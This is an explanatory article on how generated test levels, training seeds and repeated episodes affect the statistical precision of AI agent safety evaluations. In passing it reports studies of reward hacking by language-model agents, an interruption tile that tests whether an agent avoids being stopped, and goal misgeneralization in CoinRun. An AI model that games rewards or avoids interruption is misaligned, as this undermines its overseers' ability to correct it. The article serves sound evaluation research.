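# How generated test levels and small numbers of runs distort conclusions about agent safety

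## Generated levels, safety measures and the claims that rest on them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Researchers usually test whether an agent is dangerous by putting it in simulated situations, often ones that another program has written, and counting how often it does harm, rather than by running it on real machinery or with real customers. The count depends on the agent, but also on the number of attempts and on chance, which affects both the situations that come up and how training goes.

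### A grid with one lava cell

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) studies the problem in about the smallest world where it arises, a 5 × 5 grid containing the agent, one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent earns a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on the lava, and either event ends the attempt. Otherwise, the attempt ends after 50 steps with a reward of zero.

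The agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and a training procedure makes those that lead to reward more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes the grid's pixels as input and estimates how much reward each move will bring. During testing, the agent always took the move with the highest estimate. Other evaluators let an agent draw its moves at random from the policy's probabilities. The method of selecting moves is called the action rule, and it affects what repeating a test can reveal.

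A level is one arrangement of agent, goal and lava. Ignoring walls, these three pieces can occupy different cells of this grid in 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways. The level generator is the program that produces levels. It makes some arrangements more likely than others, so it defines a probability distribution over them. An episode is one attempt by the agent at one level. Researchers normally train an agent on one set of levels and test it on held-out levels, which it did not see in training. For agents built on language models, the counterpart of a level is a scenario, which consists of a role, a task, some tools and simulated users. Software such as Bloom can write scenarios in bulk.

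### Level seeds, training seeds and repeated episodes

Researchers use the words "seed" and "run" loosely for three different things. A level seed is a number that makes the generator produce one particular level. *GriddlyJS* (Bamford, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a tool for designing gridworlds, describes how such a number resets an environment to the same level every time. A training seed fixes the randomness of training, including the network's initial weights, so ten training runs with different seeds give ten different agents. In a repeated episode, the same trained agent tries the same level again.

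In the lava grid, if moves always succeed and the agent always takes its top-rated move, every repeat of an episode is identical to the first. Running the episode a hundred times then gives no more information than running it once. Repeats add information only when the agent samples its actions or the environment is random.

Training runs differ because the initial weights vary and because each agent generates its own training data, so an early accident affects what it encounters later. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare these two causes to nature and nurture in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 30 agents with one algorithm on one simple maze and found a large gap between the best and the worst. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures the spread across training runs separately from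 the spread across repeated attempts by one fixed policy.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses "seeds" for two different things. It first tests four ready-made language models in text versions of safety gridworlds, with 100 episodes from five seeds for each model. The models were not retrained between seeds, so the five seeds are five rounds of testing the same agent. The paper later reports three seeds for a model with 7 billion parameters, and those are three separate training runs. A reader who sees only "5 seeds" and "3 seeds" could easily think the first result is better supported, although the two numbers count different things.

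### Why evaluators generate levels

Early safety tests used hand-drawn levels. In the lava world of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and in the test level the bridge is one cell higher or lower. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) describes the whole suite as a "handful of preset environments".

An agent trained on a fixed level can memorize it. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a single level of a dungeon game modelled on *Zelda*. The agents averaged 6.97 points out of a possible 8 on that level, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on four other hand-made levels of the game. On three of those four, they scored worse than an agent that picks its moves uniformly at random. Testing only on the training level would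 not have revealed this failure.

Procedural generation, the algorithmic production of levels, makes memorising much harder if training uses enough levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted small sets, doing much better on the training levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. According to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), agents begin to generalise only when trained on 500 to 1,000 levels. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, the agents became competent at the first several but learned almost nothing about the game in general.

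An agent can memorise how to stay safe in particular levels, just as it can memorise how to solve them. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, warned against "safety by overfitting", in which an agent learns to avoid only the particular dangers of a few small test worlds. Kenton and colleagues saw this in the lava grid, where agents that had performed perfectly in training could still fail dangerously on unseen levels. Standard agents walked into lava on unseen levels even after training on 1,000 others.

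Generators have since become easier to make. In *AutoEnv* (2025), coding agents write a whole environment from a theme, including its rules, its level generator and a program that checks the levels. But using a generator replaces one difficulty with another, because any test covers only a tiny sample of the possible levels, and a different sample would have given a different result. Justesen and colleagues estimated that their generator could produce around 10⁸ different levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty.

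### What evaluators count as harm

The simplest measure is the unsafe rate, the share of episodes that end in the harm under study. Kenton and colleagues measured the share of test levels in which the agent stepped on lava. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure, so an agent that never moved would have had an unsafe rate of zero. For that reason, they also reported the share of levels solved.

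A side-effect score covers damage that nobody listed in advance. Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife is a gridworld where living patterns grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns reward for building some patterns and removing others, but nothing for neutral green ones. To score an episode, the software runs a copy of the level for the same number of steps without the agent's actions. It then follows both worlds through 1,000 more states and averages how often each cell holds green life. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two average maps, which measures how much green life would have to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other. A large distance means that the agent left the world very different from what it would have been otherwise.

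Constraint cost comes from work on robots and control. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), the agent incurs a cost whenever it enters a hazardous area, touches a pillar or knocks a vase. The task is to find a policy π that maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost J_C(π) at or below a threshold b. In *CRAX*, a recent benchmark of this type, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe when its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. Their formal definition is stricter because it requires expected cost to stay under the threshold from every starting state. An agent with a cost of zero in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth averages 20, so it passes the test based on average cost.

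Pursuit of the wrong goal is the hardest thing to measure. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent runs through obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. A level with the coin elsewhere is a distinguishing level, because going for the coin and going right lead to different behaviour there, whereas they looked the same in training. Langosco and colleagues counted an episode as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end, since dying or getting stuck on the way shows a lack of skill instead.

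Even on distinguishing levels, the raw count can misleadingly suggest partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent, included to measure how often a coin is just in the way, collected it in 55.50%. The standard agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could plausibly come from better dodging of monsters and lava.

All of these measures record behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, a tile may interrupt the agent, and a safe agent does not try to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a safety score of 41.27, against an approximate maximum of 40, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to pick up.

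### Claims about an agent and claims about a method

Safety tests support two kinds of claim. The first is that a particular trained agent is safe enough, meaning that its policy meets some threshold. This claim matters to someone about to deploy the agent, and it doesn't depend on what other agents the same training might have produced. The second is that one training method produces safer agents than another, so each agent tested is only a sample of what its method produces.

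Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to one laboratory rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies of rat. A subspecies may be docile on the whole and still include a bad-tempered rat, so watching one rat run the maze, however many times, is not enough to describe the subspecies.

Claims about an agent need evidence from many levels and episodes, and claims about a method also need evidence from many training runs. An evaluator who tested one agent from method A and one from method B on all 13,800 levels of the lava grid would learn only which of those two agents is safer.

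Kenton and colleagues also trained five agents with different seeds on a simplified CoinRun and compared them with ensembles, in which the five vote on each move or pool their probabilities. The five single agents give five observations of the ordinary method. Each ensemble used all five agents, so there is only one observation of each ensemble method, and the graph of results shows a spread for the single agents but none for the ensembles. The finding that ensembles did not significantly reduce catastrophes in this game therefore rests on comparing five observations of single agents with one of each ensemble method.

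### A worked example of sampling error

Suppose an evaluator draws 200 held-out levels at random from the lava generator, runs one trained agent for one episode in each, and sees it step on lava in 16 of them. The measured unsafe rate is 16/200, or 8%. A different random set of 200 levels would probably have given a slightly different rate.

Variance measures this scatter. It is the average squared distance of a result from the mean. For a result that is either 1 (lava) or 0 (no lava), with rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), here 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. Averaging over n independent levels divides it by n. The square root of what remains is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one:

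SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.0736/200) ≈ 0.019

The standard error is 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 4.2% to 11.8%. The "95%" means that if the evaluator repeated the exercise many times with new levels, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

If "safe enough" means an unsafe rate below 10%, the 8% observed over these 200 levels does not establish that the agent is safe enough, because the interval around it extends above 10%. The same rate over four times as many levels (64 failures in 800) would give an interval half as wide, from 6.1% to 9.9%, which is just below the threshold.

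Bias is an error that remains on average however often one repeats the test. Suppose half of the 200 levels had accidentally come from the training set, where this agent never fails. The expected result would fall from 8% to 4%, and testing on thousands more levels from the same mixture would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. SafeLife's side-effect score also has a small bias. In levels with random dynamics, two worlds that no agent has touched still become different, so the score is above zero when it should be zero. Wainwright and Eckersley estimate it at roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. Adding more levels doesn't reduce this error, but following each world through more states does.

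### The test set, the generator and deployment

The 16 failures give an interval from 4.2% to 11.8% for one question, and they can also serve as evidence on two others.

If the question is only about these 200 levels, and the agent and the grid are both deterministic, 8% is the exact answer and the standard error is zero. Limiting the question this way is reasonable when the test set matters in its own right, for instance as a list of known hazards that an agent must pass.

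More often, the evaluator wants the rate over all the levels the generator can produce, and the interval is the right one for that. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for tests of language models, between "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" over the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for how the questions were selected, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in the population. Intervals based on the usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by √n, are valid for the population but wider than necessary for the fixed set.

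*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses three conditions for generalizing from a sample of levels to the generator that produced them. They concern whether the test data are independent of the model, how the data were drawn, and whether there are enough of them for the required precision. Developers weaken the independence when they keep adjusting an agent after looking at its results on the same 200 levels. This can considerably increase the number of levels needed, though it does not always invalidate the inference.

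Deployment, the setting in which people will use the agent, is a third target, and no formula based on the 200 levels can estimate performance there. Justesen and colleagues trained agents on generated levels of gradually rising difficulty in a game modelled on *Frogger*. The agents won 57% of episodes on new generated levels at the hardest setting, but none on five human-designed levels of comparable difficulty. The 57% was a fair estimate of performance on the generator's levels, but it did not predict performance on the human-designed ones.

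*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) turns this into a design rule that the claim determines what counts as an independent unit of evidence. Researchers who want to claim robustness to a new type of alteration should keep one whole type out of tuning, and those who want to claim that a system will work in another office should run the complete task there. Adding items to the benchmark makes its figure more precise but doesn't provide either kind of evidence.

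## How uncertainty divides among training runs, levels and episodes

The interval of 4.2% to 11.8% for the lava grid described one trained agent that played each level once. In studies of training methods, researchers usually train several agents, give them all the same held-out levels, and let each agent try each level several times. The episodes are not independent, because ten attempts by one agent at one level share both the agent and the level. An evaluator who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will overestimate the precision of the result.

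### The variance of a mean unsafe rate

Suppose R trained agents each play the same L levels E times, which makes R × L × E episodes. Let y be 1 if an episode ends in harm and 0 if it does not. The outcome of episode e, by agent r on level l, is then a sum of five parts:

yᵣₗₑ = μ + aᵣ + bₗ + cᵣₗ + εᵣₗₑ

Here μ is the unsafe rate of the training method, averaged over all the agents it could produce and all the levels the generator could produce. The term a is how much more dangerous this agent is than the average agent, and b is how much more dangerous agents in general are on this level than on the average level. The term c is how much more or less dangerous this agent is on this level than a and b would predict, and ε is the luck of the single episode. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applies this model to agents in generated gridworlds. The model comes from generalizability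 theory, a branch of statistics long used to analyze test scores and ratings.

The four deviations each average zero, and their variances are the variance components. The mean over all episodes equals μ plus the average of R agent deviations, L level deviations, RL deviations for agent-level pairs and RLE episode deviations. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, so:

Var(mean) = σ²run/R + σ²level/L + σ²run×level/(RL) + σ²episode/(RLE)

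The run component, σ²run, measures how much agents trained with different seeds differ in their true unsafe rates. Only training more agents reduces its contribution.

The level component, σ²level, measures how much more dangerous some levels are than others for every agent. If the sample happens to include many levels with lava beside the start, all the agents' rates rise together. Only sampling more levels, rather than training more agents, will average this out.

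The interaction component, σ²run×level, is large when different agents fail on different levels. One agent may have learned to avoid lava on its left but not on its right, and another the reverse. Adding agents or levels reduces this component's contribution to the uncertainty.

The episode component, σ²episode, is the variation between replays of the same level by the same agent. It is zero if the agent always takes its top-rated move in a deterministic grid.

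The number of episodes per level, E, appears only in the last term. A thousand replays would show precisely how these R agents behave on these L levels, but would add no new agents or levels.

### 5,000 episodes spent in two ways

If the average unsafe rate p is 10%, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), or 0.09. As an illustration, this might divide into 0.0016 for runs, 0.0300 for levels, 0.0084 for their interaction and 0.0500 for episodes. The square root of the run component is 0.04, so agents' true rates typically lie about 4 percentage points from the average. The same calculation gives about 17 points for levels. The spread across levels can exceed the 10% average if most levels are nearly harmless and a few are very dangerous.

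An evaluator with five agents could have each play 100 levels ten times, or 1,000 levels once. Both designs use 5,000 episodes.

| Source | Component | Contribution with 100 levels × 10 episodes | Contribution with 1,000 levels × 1 episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.0016 | 0.000320 | 0.000320 |
| Levels | 0.0300 | 0.000300 | 0.000030 |
| Run × level | 0.0084 | 0.000017 | 0.000002 |
| Episodes | 0.0500 | 0.000010 | 0.000010 |
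| Total variance | 0.0900 | 0.000647 | 0.000362 |
| Standard error | | 2.5 points | 1.9 points |

If the evaluator wrongly treated all 5,000 episodes as independent, the standard error would be √(0.09/5,000), or 0.42 points, in both designs. With 100 levels, that is too small by a factor of six, because the 5,000 episodes contain only as much information as about 139 independent ones. The evaluator would report an interval from 9.2% to 10.8%, when the components give one from about 5% to 15%. Having only five runs widens the correct interval further.

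Replaying each of the 100 levels a thousand times instead of ten would take half a million episodes and reduce the standard error from 2.54 to 2.52 points. Using 1,000 levels would reduce it much more, but differences between runs would then make up 88% of the remaining variance, and only training more agents would reduce that part.

In simulated control tasks, *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) separates variance due to training from variance due to a finite number of test episodes. Episode variance was high in some tasks and low in others. But with the common design of ten training seeds and ten episodes, sampling more episodes did not reduce total variance much.

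### Terms that drop out when the claim is narrower

The full formula applies to claims about a training method over all the levels a generator can produce, and narrower claims need fewer terms. The table uses the same components and assumes 100 levels played ten times each, with five agents for claims about the method and one for claims about a single agent.

| Claim | Variance | Standard error |
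|---|---|---|
| The method, on all levels from the generator | all four terms | 2.5 points |
| The method, on these 100 levels only | σ²run/R + σ²run×level/(RL) + σ²episode/(RLE) | 1.9 points |
| One agent, on all levels from the generator | (σ²level + σ²run×level)/L + σ²episode/(LE) | 2.1 points |
| One agent, on these 100 levels only | σ²episode/(LE) | 0.7 points |

A claim about only these 100 levels doesn't extend to other levels, so the level term drops out of the formula. Reveron-Fonseca therefore puts that term in brackets and includes it only in claims about new maps. The interaction term stays because newly trained agents would fail on different levels among the 100.

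When the claim concerns one agent, the run term disappears. The level and interaction components merge because each level has only one degree of danger for that agent. If the agent plays each level once, the three remaining components add up to its p(1 − p) divided by L, which is why the simple formula gave the right answer for the lava grid.

The formula also changes if each agent gets its own set of levels. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) uses this nested design and gives the variance as σ²seed/m + σ²env/(mK) + σ²traj/(mKN), for m seeds, K environments per seed and N attempts in each environment. Because no two agents share a level, adding agents now reduces the level term too. In the worked example, giving each of the five agents its own 100 levels would lower the standard error from 2.5 to 2.0 points without any extra episodes. But this design makes two agents or methods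 harder to compare, because one might have drawn easier levels.

### Estimating the components

An evaluator can estimate all four components from one table of outcomes, as long as each agent plays each level at least twice. The scatter of repeated episodes around their average gives σ²episode. The evaluator then averages the episodes for each agent-level pair and subtracts the overall differences between agents and between levels. The remaining scatter is interaction plus some episode noise, and subtracting the noise leaves σ²run×level. Similar subtractions on the agents' averages and the levels' averages give σ²run and σ²level. When a component is small, the subtraction can produce a negative number, which Reveron-Fonseca reports as zero.

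Reveron-Fonseca trained 60 agents to find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps in a generated 7 × 7 grid. Thirty agents used one kind of neural network and 30 used another, and all of them could see only a 5 × 5 patch in front of them. After training, each agent played 64 test maps and then replayed them three times with new random draws for its actions.

The share of the spread that came from evaluation noise depended strongly on the score. With the plain success rate, about ten pairs of agents, one of each kind per training seed, were enough to detect a 10-point difference. Another score was a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, which required two consecutive checks above a threshold. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the spread in that verdict, and detecting the same difference with it would take about a hundred pairs. This task measures skill rather than harm,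 but a safety report that turns unsafe rates into "pass" and "fail" could have the same problem, especially for agents close to the threshold.

Estimates of the variance components can also be badly wrong when they rest on a few units. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in information that an agent stores for itself, divides its variance between the language model used and a seed that, like a level seed, determines the test case by selecting the topic and the false value inserted. With three seeds, the seed seemed to account for 2.0% of the variance and the model for 94.4%. With nine seeds, the figures were 68.8% and 14.2%. Anyone using the three-seed estimates to plan a larger study would have added more models instead of the seeds it needed.

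### Scenarios, instances and samples

Tests of language-model agents often involve a single finished agent, so there is no training-run term to estimate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe three layers for this case. A scenario is a set of tools and a starting state for a simulated setting such as a shop or a bank. An instance is one task within a scenario and corresponds to a level. A sample is one attempt at that task and corresponds to an episode.

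Each instance has its own probability of success, p, for the agent under test. If these probabilities have variance τ² across instances, and the agent tries each of M instances N times, the variance of the mean pass rate is:

Var(mean) = τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN)

where E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(1 − p) over instances. This is the one-agent formula from the table above in different notation.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the formula with simulated data for 20 tasks, whose success probabilities they drew evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts at each task, the average pass rate was 48.25%. The standard error was 2.5 points when they treated the 400 attempts as independent, but 7.3 points when they grouped them by task. As they added attempts, up to 100 per task, the standard error that assumed independence kept falling, while the grouped one was still limited by the small number of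 tasks.

The same reasoning applies one layer up, to whole scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu analysed Thinkingbox, a benchmark with five simulated businesses and about 100 tasks in each. Before further training, the language model Qwen-3.8-27b had pass rates from 45.7% in consulting services to 64.0% in retail. The published figures imply a standard error for the overall average of about 1.5 percentage points if only these five businesses matter, and about 3.3 points if they are a sample of the businesses where someone might use the agent. Adding more tasks in the same five businesses would barely reduce the second figure.

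All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent draws from some population. Milletarì and Kundu stress that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model.

### Mixed models in NIST AI 800-3

NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy also depends on the level term, which only generalized accuracy includes. The full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), compares ways of estimating the two. It uses simulated data and the results of 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual).

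They compared a simple average and its usual standard error with two other methods, a "regression-free" method that uses several trials per question and a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). A GLMM models the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), as the sum of a language model's ability and a question's difficulty. The difficulties are random draws from a distribution whose spread the evaluator estimates. Using log-odds keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1.

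On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar accuracies but 95% intervals of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much wider intervals than the regression-free method. For generalized accuracy, the simple average gave the widest intervals, followed by the regression-free method and then the GLMM. The GLMM's greater precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

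A GLMM also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models that NIST tested averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". Compared with Formal Fallacies, their performance on Penguins was more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from one question to another. By the variance formula, repeating questions would therefore reduce the error proportionally more for Formal Fallacies.

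### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, expresses this division as one number. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups:

ρ = σ²between/(σ²between + σ²within)

If the groups are levels and their members are repeated episodes, ρ = 1 means that every replay of a level ends the same way, so repeats add no information. With ρ = 0, all levels are equally dangerous, and a replay gives as much information as a new level.

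For n groups of m episodes, the variance of the mean is σ²between/n + σ²within/(nm). If σ² is the total variance, the between-group part is ρσ² and the within-group part is (1 − ρ)σ². Substituting these gives:

Var(mean) = (σ²/(nm)) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is what the variance would be if all nm episodes were independent. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases that variance. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative.

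For one agent in the worked example, ρ is 0.0384/0.0884, or 0.43. With ten episodes per level, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.43, or about 4.9, so 1,000 episodes give about as much information as 200 independent ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* had 45 runs, five on each of nine seeds. With ρ at 0.688, the design effect was 3.75, so the 45 runs gave as much information as 12 independent runs. The paper repeated the measurement with 44 seeds under two further conditions and found a design effect between 3.08 and 3.66.

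### Clustered standard errors

The design-effect formula assumes groups of equal size. Clustered standard errors do not need this assumption or a separate estimate of ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for tests of language models whose questions come in related groups. For n scores s with mean s̄, the calculation is:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of [Σ within the group of (s − s̄)]² )

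The evaluator subtracts the overall mean from every score, adds up the differences within each group, squares each total, and adds the squares. If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, their differences add up and the squared total is large, but if the scores are unrelated, the differences mostly cancel.

Miller compared clustered standard errors with ordinary ones for Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions in 1,045 groups. The square of this ratio is the design effect. It is about 9.3 for DROP, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

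Choosing the groups is harder when several agents play the same levels, because each episode belongs to two groups, its agent's and its level's. In the worked example, clustering by level alone gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, which leaves out differences between agents, and clustering by agent alone gives about 1.9, which leaves out differences between levels. Clustering by both gives the correct figure of 2.5.

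### Intraclass correlation on agent benchmarks

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation on two benchmarks for agents. GAIA tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES tests the ability to find and combine facts from several documents. Most agents made 64 attempts at each question. Another language model judged the answers, so any inconsistency in the judge also counts as inconsistency in the agent. On GAIA, the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, were:

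| GAIA difficulty | Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ρ | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

On 50 questions from FRAMES, ρ ranged from 0.496 for GPT-5 with search to 0.735 for GPT-4o with search. So on most of these tests, over half the variance came from differences between questions, which more attempts at the same questions cannot reduce.

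GPT-4o made 64 attempts at each of the 53 easiest GAIA questions, or 3,392 in total. A standard formula in the paper by Mustahsan and colleagues treats all attempts as independent and would give a margin of error of ±1.4 points. The interval they report is 14.0% to 31.4%, or ±8.7 points. The difference comes from the design effect, which is about 36 with ρ at 0.561 and 64 attempts per question. The margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect, or about 6 times.

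Mustahsan and colleagues also use ρ to measure an agent's consistency, which is less convincing. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o because its ρ on the hardest GAIA questions was 0.629, compared with 0.304 for GPT-4o. But ρ is a ratio, and it can rise because results differ more between questions. Their figures imply that the variance between attempts at the same question was about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more from one attempt to the next. GPT-4o's varied less because it nearly always failed. The same caution applies to safety tests in which harm is rare and almost every episode ends the same way.

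The estimate of ρ also depends on the number of attempts per question. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, it fell from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.304 with 64. With only two attempts, each question's average is partly luck, and the estimate includes some of that luck as if it were a real difference between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues found that estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts on the easier questions and about 32 on the hardest.

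### When repeated episodes help more

Repeating episodes on each level is more valuable when the aim is to compare two agents on the same levels. A level that is equally dangerous for both adds the same amount to each agent's unsafe rate, so subtracting one rate from the other removes it. The difference still includes episode noise and the effect of levels that are harder for one agent than for the other.

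In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the noise from repeated answers and from the choice of questions for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. In paired comparisons, the noise from repeated answers was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models typically had to reach 11 points to be significant if the evaluator ignored the pairing. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang also warns against using the spread between repeated runs on the same questions as the only measure of uncertainty, because it doesn't measure the noise from the choice of questions.

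Making an agent always choose its most probable action to remove episode noise can increase the variance between levels. Miller advises against the equivalent step for language models, unless people will use the model that way. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12, and repeating the questions often enough brings the variance per question close to that figure. If the model always gives its more probable answer, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions rises to 1/4, which repeats cannot reduce.

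For agents built on language models, scores also vary with the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. It measured reliability as the share of score variance that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked, so 1 is perfect. For rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For rankings of the underlying models, it was between 0.148 and 0.841, because some models did better with one scaffold and others with another. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Nine of the benchmarks came from one leaderboard, and each of those had results from only two or three scaffolds.

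## How the choice of test levels changes a result

The variance formula treats the test levels as a random sample from the generator, but whether they are one depends on how evaluators make the test set. Evaluators choose the generator's settings, draw level seeds, decide whether to keep the same levels for later tests, run the agent, and average the results. Each step can change the measured unsafe rate even if the agent stays the same.

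### Generator settings and faulty levels

The level generator's settings determine which population of levels a result describes. Procgen has an easy and a hard setting, each of which refers to a whole distribution of levels. Cobbe and colleagues note that individual levels vary greatly in difficulty under both settings.

SafeLife's generator has finer controls. It changes one cell at a time until the pattern of life on the board is stable. One setting fixes the minimum share of occupied cells, and another, the temperature, controls how sprawling the patterns become. Evaluators can also add spawners, which create new life at random. A sparser board gives the agent less to damage, so Wainwright and Eckersley divide the damage by the maximum possible in each level.

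Generators sometimes fail to produce a usable level. SafeLife's pattern algorithm may never finish, so it stops after a set number of steps and returns an empty board. If such boards got into a safety test, every agent would look harmless on them. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen levels are solvable, but the generator does not guarantee that every level is.

Filtering out unsolvable levels can also affect the result. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), which tests four-legged robots, counts a level as solvable if any run of any tested method succeeds there at least once. Under this rule, adding a stronger method to the comparison can add harder levels to the test set that all the methods face.

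### Drawing the level seeds

Different seeds can produce the same level. Suppose an evaluator trains an agent on 1,000 random levels of the 5 × 5 lava grid and tests it on 200 levels with new seeds. If the generator makes all 13,800 arrangements equally likely, about 14 of the 200 test levels will be identical to a training level. Reveron-Fonseca avoided this problem by computing a fingerprint of each map's layout and starting position and removing repeats within and between sets of maps.

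The number of seeds matters too. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game, an agent climbs through floors with locked doors, puzzles and enemies, and one seed determines the whole tower. The paper *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) recommends training on 100 towers and testing five times on each of five others, which it calls a test of "weak generalization". Its test of "strong generalization" also changes the visual theme to one the agent never saw in training. Unity's public competition used the same split of towers, according to the company's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*.

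With the variance components from the earlier worked example, where one agent's average unsafe rate was 10%, testing on only five levels would give a standard error of at least 8.8 percentage points, however many times the agent replayed them. A tower contains more variety than a small maze, but weak agents see only its first few floors. In Juliani and colleagues' results, agents trained on a single tower with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) completed an average of 1.2 floors in the held-out towers, compared with 0.8 for PPO agents trained on 100 towers. It would be surprising if training on more towers made agents worse at new ones, and with five test towers the difference could easily be chance.

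### Fixed test sets

SafeLife's designers generated a fixed set of 100 benchmark levels for each type of task. Each level is a 26 × 26 grid, and the agent must do at least half of its task before it can leave by the exit. Wainwright and Eckersley had each agent play every level ten times, and reported its side-effect score and the share of the task it completed. Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* describes five more fixed levels for checking an agent during training, so that developers can keep the 100 for the final test.

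Procgen's protocol fixes the training set but not the test set. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels in hard mode or 200 in easy mode, then testing on new levels drawn from the generator's full distribution. Two laboratories that follow this protocol will normally test on different levels.

Testing every agent on the same fixed set of levels makes comparisons more precise. In Reveron-Fonseca's red-ball experiment, an evaluator would need 21 pairs of agents to estimate the difference in success between the two kinds of network to within ±5 percentage points on the 64 fixed test maps. Estimating it equally well for new maps from the generator would take 178 pairs.

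For the simpler network on its own, the variance between maps was 0.0911, compared with 0.0032 between training seeds. With 64 maps, variation between maps alone gives a margin of about ±7.4 points. Training more agents would not reduce that margin, so reaching ±5 points would take at least 140 maps.

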